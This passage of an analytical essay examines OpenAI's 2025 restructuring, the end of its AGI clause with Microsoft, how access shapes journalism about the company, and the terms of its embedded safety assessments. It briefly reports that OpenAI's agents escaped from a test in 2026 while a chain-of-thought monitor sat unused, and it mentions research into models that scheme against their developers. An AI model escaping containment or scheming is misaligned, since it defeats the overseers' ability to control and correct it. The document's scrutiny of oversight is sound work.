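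ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives OpenAI's side. The company called the matter a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

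Korbak may have broken a company rule by telling METR something, and he may also have thought that METR needed to know it. An outsider would want to know what the rule said, and whether OpenAI enforces it as strictly when no outside investigator is involved. OpenAI may have a duty not to publish personnel matters, so its silence proves little. But three years earlier, most of the staff had refused to accept a similar silence from the board.

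### What happened to the nonprofit's control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit board's control of the company. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder and run charitable projects in fields such as health and education. The plan needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. Fortune reported that Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton were among the former employees who signed an open letter opposing the plan.

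The attorneys general rejected most of the plan. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against it, went through the final October 2025 terms in 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *OpenAI*, recorded about a week later. The new public benefit corporation's founding document includes the nonprofit's mission, which takes precedence over profit on safety and security. The nonprofit appoints and can dismiss the corporation's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release.

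Altman helped lead that committee when it began in May 2024. Morris (2024) noted in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that he announced it only weeks after dismantling the Superalignment team. By the time of the restructuring, Altman was no longer on the committee. Its four members included Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him in 2023.

The attorneys general also secured regular meetings with OpenAI's board and senior staff, and 21 days' notice of any change that might weaken their oversight. They can sue if OpenAI breaks the agreements.

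Whitmer thought all this was much better than the December plan but still "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". Before the restructuring, the nonprofit board could order the company to do anything. Now the mission has priority only on safety and security. Outside investors can also remove a director if two-thirds of them agree. The New Yorker adds that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so most of those who are supposed to restrain the business also run it. Whitmer worried that four part-time volunteers with no staff of their own would not dare to block a product worth billions.

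The new financial terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does fairly well, but much worse if it becomes as rich as its founders thought an AGI company might. The nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. It received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus the right to more shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold within 15 years. Suppose, using invented figures, that the caps had totaled $300 billion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $200 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms and would get $52 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $700 billion under the old terms and would get $260 billion under the new ones, before counting any extra shares.

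The attorneys general seem to have preserved a narrow but important form of control. The board lost less power than it appears to have lost on paper, because its unlimited power had already failed against Altman in November 2023. That failure is also a reason to doubt the committee's power to halt a release. The committee might have been responsible for the slowdown of August 2026, but OpenAI has not said who made that decision.

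### The end of the AGI clause

The restructuring also changed the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract. When Microsoft first invested, in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The nonprofit was to govern AGI and anything after it on humanity's behalf. The Charter's definition of AGI was the only public one.

Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that an undisclosed 2023 agreement defined AGI in financial terms. Under the agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems were capable of generating about $100 billion in profits, the maximum owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

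This test is more precise than anything in the Charter, but it measures earnings rather than ability. A system might outperform people at most work and still earn little because rivals sell the same thing cheaply. The test also changed whom the clause protected. The 2019 wording denied a commercial partner any rights to AGI, whereas under the 2023 test Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay Microsoft all it was owed.

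OpenAI and Microsoft made that agreement in the same year that Altman gave Levy vague answers about how anyone would recognise AGI. The public record doesn't give the month, so the $100 billion figure may not have existed when Altman and Levy talked. If it did, Altman had a specific answer, but it was confidential and would have sounded odd next to the Charter.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run to 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner. Whitmer called the loss of the nonprofit's exclusive claim to AGI "poignant" and thought it was the one part of the deal where the attorneys general had not managed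 to help the public.

The panel existed on paper for six months. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April they announced that Microsoft would keep a licence until 2032, but that it would no longer be exclusive. They also said OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took that phrase to mean that the clause was no longer in effect.

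In September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, and Brockman greeted it with "Welcome to the AGI era." Six months earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to consider whether that counted as a declaration of AGI. Also in September, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), the magazine's editor presented Altman with the Charter's definition of AGI. Altman accepted it, but said that people had many definitions and that there could be "too much focus on the pedantic".

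## How much can a portrait based on access show?

In May 2025 an interviewer from Columbia Journalism Review raised a common complaint with Levy, that coverage of AI companies spreads their own story unless it criticises them or exposes wrongdoing. Levy replied that he doesn't go into a company "to trash them". If its people give him access, he gives them a fair hearing, and he also talks to critics and other outsiders. He wants the article to show who these people are and how they work, so that a critic can later cite what they told him. Whatever side of the argument about AI you are on, he said, you can "use what you want from the story".

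Readers used details from Levy's OpenAI profile to draw their own conclusions about the company. Within weeks, C_NCENTRATE's interviewer quoted the café aside to Levy as a reason to doubt the company's ethics. In The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero based his theory of the OpenAI bubble on a passage from the profile that he admired.

Levy also told CJR he has an "ironclad rule" that what he finds inside a place is always more interesting than what he expected. When he profiled Anthropic, he hadn't planned to write about how its staff treated their AI model, Claude, almost as another employee, but it kept coming up in the meetings he sat in on. For a profile of Microsoft, he asked for interviews about its anticompetitive behaviour towards Slack, the workplace messaging company. He thought this kind of balance "gives the whole package credibility".

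Microsoft also benefits from the portrait's credibility. A company that gives a fair-minded reporter access gets a more believable portrait than its publicists could write, and that makes a few awkward paragraphs worth accepting.

### Who gets in

Levy thinks his "reputation for telling fair stories" helped him get access to Anthropic. It mattered less when he started. In 1984 he called Microsoft to say he was coming, and he was soon in Bill Gates's office with no publicist in the room. Now, he said, even the head of a four-person startup might have a PR firm that wants to sit in. After he published a book about Facebook, the company told him he had done a fair job and that "no one will ever get this access again". Mark Zuckerberg has since talked to podcasters who don't press him.

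Companies choose which reporters get access, and readers never see the profiles that other reporters would have written. Even if every published profile is honest, together they are a biased sample.

Karen Hao got access to OpenAI once, in 2019, when she was a junior reporter at MIT Technology Review. Her editor had suggested a profile, and she spent three days at the company. Cadwalladr (2026) published Hao's recollections of the visit in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*. Hao had expected openness from a nonprofit that advertised it, but OpenAI tightly controlled what she saw and whom she met. Early in her first meeting, with Brockman and Sutskever, she asked why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this particular problem. She had meant it as an easy question, but Brockman paused for about 12 seconds.

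After Hao's profile came out in 2020, OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years, according to *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025). Hao later learned that Altman had told staff in an email that the article was bad and would affect fundraising, but that a public fight would only give it more attention. While she was working on her book, *Empire of AI*, the company invited her to interview employees at its headquarters and then withdrew the invitation.

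Cadwalladr raised with Hao the charge that technology companies cultivate journalists and "drip-feed them information" in exchange for the narratives they want. Hao said this was still "hugely" common and blamed the failing economics of journalism, which leave publications dependent on scoops for traffic and subscriptions.

Nothing in this shows that Levy softened anything to keep his access. He also has a tie to OpenAI's opponents in court, since he sits on the council of the Authors Guild, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft. He told CJR that he abstained from the vote on suing because he covers both companies. But the arrangement could protect OpenAI without corrupting any reporter, because the company only had to keep inviting reporters it expected to be fair and stop inviting the one who had hurt it.

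### Four accounts of the same company

For the 2020 profile, Hao spent three days inside OpenAI. She also drew on some internal documents and nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends of the company and outside experts. She wrote that the way OpenAI worked in private did not match the ideals it professed in public, and described a staff under growing pressure to raise money and obsessed with secrecy and image. Many of her sources insisted on anonymity because they had no permission to talk or feared retaliation, so readers couldn't judge whether a given source had a grudge.

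Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes risks from AI seriously, argued online about Hao's profile. One accused Hao of setting out to stab OpenAI in the back and advised people not to trust her again. Another relayed a comment by Rao Kambhampati, a prominent AI researcher who had himself criticised OpenAI, that the piece had the tone of a hit piece "without an actual hit".

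Others thought the tone was harsher than the content but the main points were sound. A laboratory that calls itself OpenAI should expect people to want openness. Its announcements did read like hype. In the one about Microsoft's 2019 investment, OpenAI promised, without qualification, a platform "which will scale to AGI". Somebody replied that such hype was common across the field, which was true, but that hardly excused a company that wanted the public to trust it on safety.

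One commenter argued that publicly warning people about Hao would improve journalists' incentives and make journalism fairer, because uncharitable writers would get fewer invitations and less information. Hao and Cadwalladr complain about this same bargain. It might make journalism fairer if sources could reliably tell unfair articles from ones they simply disliked.

Hao's central claim has held up better than Kambhampati's dismissal of it, though he had a point about the evidence available in 2020, much of which concerned atmosphere. Later examples of the gap she described include the confidential $100 billion definition of AGI and the computing power that the Superalignment team was promised but never received.

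The sources in Levy's 2023 article spoke under their own names, an advantage Hao's article lacked. Radford's account of testing GPT-1 is useful partly because readers know who is talking and can allow for his pride in the work. Levy's access also let him record how strongly the researchers believed in what they were building. It helped him little with the relationship between Altman and the board. His hosts had no reason to bring that up, since they worked for a company that was courting governments and customers, and many of them owned part of it.

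Hao had to report her 2025 book from outside OpenAI. According to Cadwalladr, Hao conducted over 250 interviews, and Deck says these included more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives. She also spoke to competitors and critics. She had company memos and Slack messages, so she could compare what people said with what they had written at the time, which is hard to do on a visit guided by the company.

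Hao also found people whom staff at headquarters were unlikely to introduce to her. Mophat Okinyi, a contractor in Nairobi, reviewed about 15,000 pieces of sexual text a month, some of it describing child abuse, to help train OpenAI's content filters. He earned less than $13 a day. Okinyi told Hao that the work left him depressed and contributed to the end of his marriage. Like every worker in his position, he had an interest in better pay and conditions, but that doesn't make the wage figure less accurate.

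The book also has a thesis, which Hao sets out in the prologue (*An Excerpt from Empire of AI*). She compares AI companies to colonial empires that seize other people's resources and labour, and calls AGI "largely rhetorical", an excuse for seeking more wealth and power. In an interview for Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she called the pursuit of AGI "a faith-based idea".

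Levy's believers now look closer to the truth on this point than Hao does. By August 2026 OpenAI was demonstrating a group of 16 AI agents that solved research-level mathematics problems together. A writer convinced that the goal is a pretext will tend to underrate the staff who say they are close to it. Hao may still be right about who bears the technology's burdens and who profits from it. She also acknowledged that her interviews couldn't settle whether Altman believes the grand claims about AGI or just finds them useful, telling Scientific American that this was "really hard to figure out."

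For the New Yorker's 2026 investigation, Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people and had the Sutskever memos and Amodei's private notes, which run to over 200 pages according to Tech Brew. Farrow told WNYC Studios that they also spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, so reporters can investigate a chief executive critically and still have access to him, at least when he knows the article will appear anyway.

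Their editor, David Remnick, had interviewed Altman in 2023, the year of Levy's profile. He recalled on the same programme that it was "like interviewing a cloud" and that he came away unhappy with his own performance. Farrow's theory was that Altman "very often wants what you want in this moment". If so, an interview with Altman partly reflects the interviewer's own concerns, however long it is. Farrow and Marantz could instead compare what Altman had told different people about the same events.

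Many of those people had their own motives. Semafor noted that Amodei and Sutskever both later founded rival AI companies. Musk was suing. Farrow said he received close to a dozen calls from officials, investors and rivals pushing lurid claims about Altman's private life. Intermediaries, some of them paid by Musk, supplied dossiers. After months of checking, Farrow and Marantz found no evidence for the most persistent claim and wrote that it appeared to be untrue.

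Plenty of people in the industry treated the false story as common knowledge, just as plenty of people told Farrow that Altman lies. They all talk to one another, so the number of people repeating a charge couldn't show whether it was true. The memos and notes are better evidence because people wrote them closer to the events, although they still chose what to write down.

Condé Nast, which owns both Wired and the New Yorker, announced a licensing deal with OpenAI in August 2024. That was too late to influence Levy's article, and the deal evidently didn't stop the New Yorker from publishing its own. A more serious limitation of the New Yorker article is its focus on one man. Hao told Cadwalladr that people can become obsessed with whether an executive is a good or bad person, as if finding a better one would solve the problem. She thinks the problem is that anyone in Altman's job makes decisions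 for billions of people who have no formal way to hold him to account.

### TIME's two weeks inside

Magazines still publish portraits based on access. For *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, TIME's August 2026 cover story, Alex Heath spent two weeks at OpenAI's headquarters and talked to Altman for more than two hours. He also interviewed over 20 executives, employees, investors, customers and competitors, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site ifanr.

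OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public and had fallen behind Anthropic in revenue. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, "We clearly had some missteps as a company." He admitted that OpenAI was behind where it had wanted to be in both its products and the first stage of training its models.

Heath also got a more important admission. OpenAI paused the training of more powerful models after its agents escaped from a test that summer. It already had a tool to monitor a model's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, and raise an alarm, but had not switched it on because it had underestimated what its models could do.

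That fact is damaging, and it is an argument for giving reporters access. It is also about the most flattering explanation available, since it attributes the lapse to the product being better than expected. Former employees tend to reveal details later, such as whether someone at OpenAI had asked for the tool to be on and who turned them down.

### Assessors instead of reporters

In November 2026 OpenAI gave access to a different kind of outsider. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for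 delays. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms of its access in detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also study some of OpenAI's private tests for deception and a large number of transcripts from past training runs. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access.

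The access given to Transluce and METR provides far better evidence about the models than any magazine writer gets. Radford could only describe his late-night tests to Levy, whereas Transluce's staff can read the transcripts and run their own tests. METR is due to examine bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run.

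A reporter has much more freedom to publish than an evaluator embedded at OpenAI. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes that rule along with a better one, under which OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. On Apollo's terms, Levy could have printed his café aside that OpenAI's researchers found building AGI more exciting than making it safe only if OpenAI had formally confirmed it or he could establish it independently.

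Employees with worries will also find a reporter easier to approach than an outside assessor. If someone who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But Korbak says OpenAI had fired him only weeks earlier over how he communicated with METR, so even approved employees may choose their words carefully.

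Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had fallen short of the pledge, but was glad that it had let in credible assessors without being forced to.

Like Levy, the assessors have to consider whether OpenAI will invite them back. Transluce hopes to return for a broader assessment in early 2027 but hasn't yet settled the terms with OpenAI. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work. He also cited The Information's report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

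Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. A magazine could print a similar note under a profile, listing the interviews the company declined and those where a publicist sat in.

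None of the four groups has the job of checking whether OpenAI's executives are candid with their directors. But Transluce will give all its findings, unredacted, to the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, and it can take a dispute directly to the committee. McCauley had no such channel when she was a director, and she learned of the India test only through an employee's tip.
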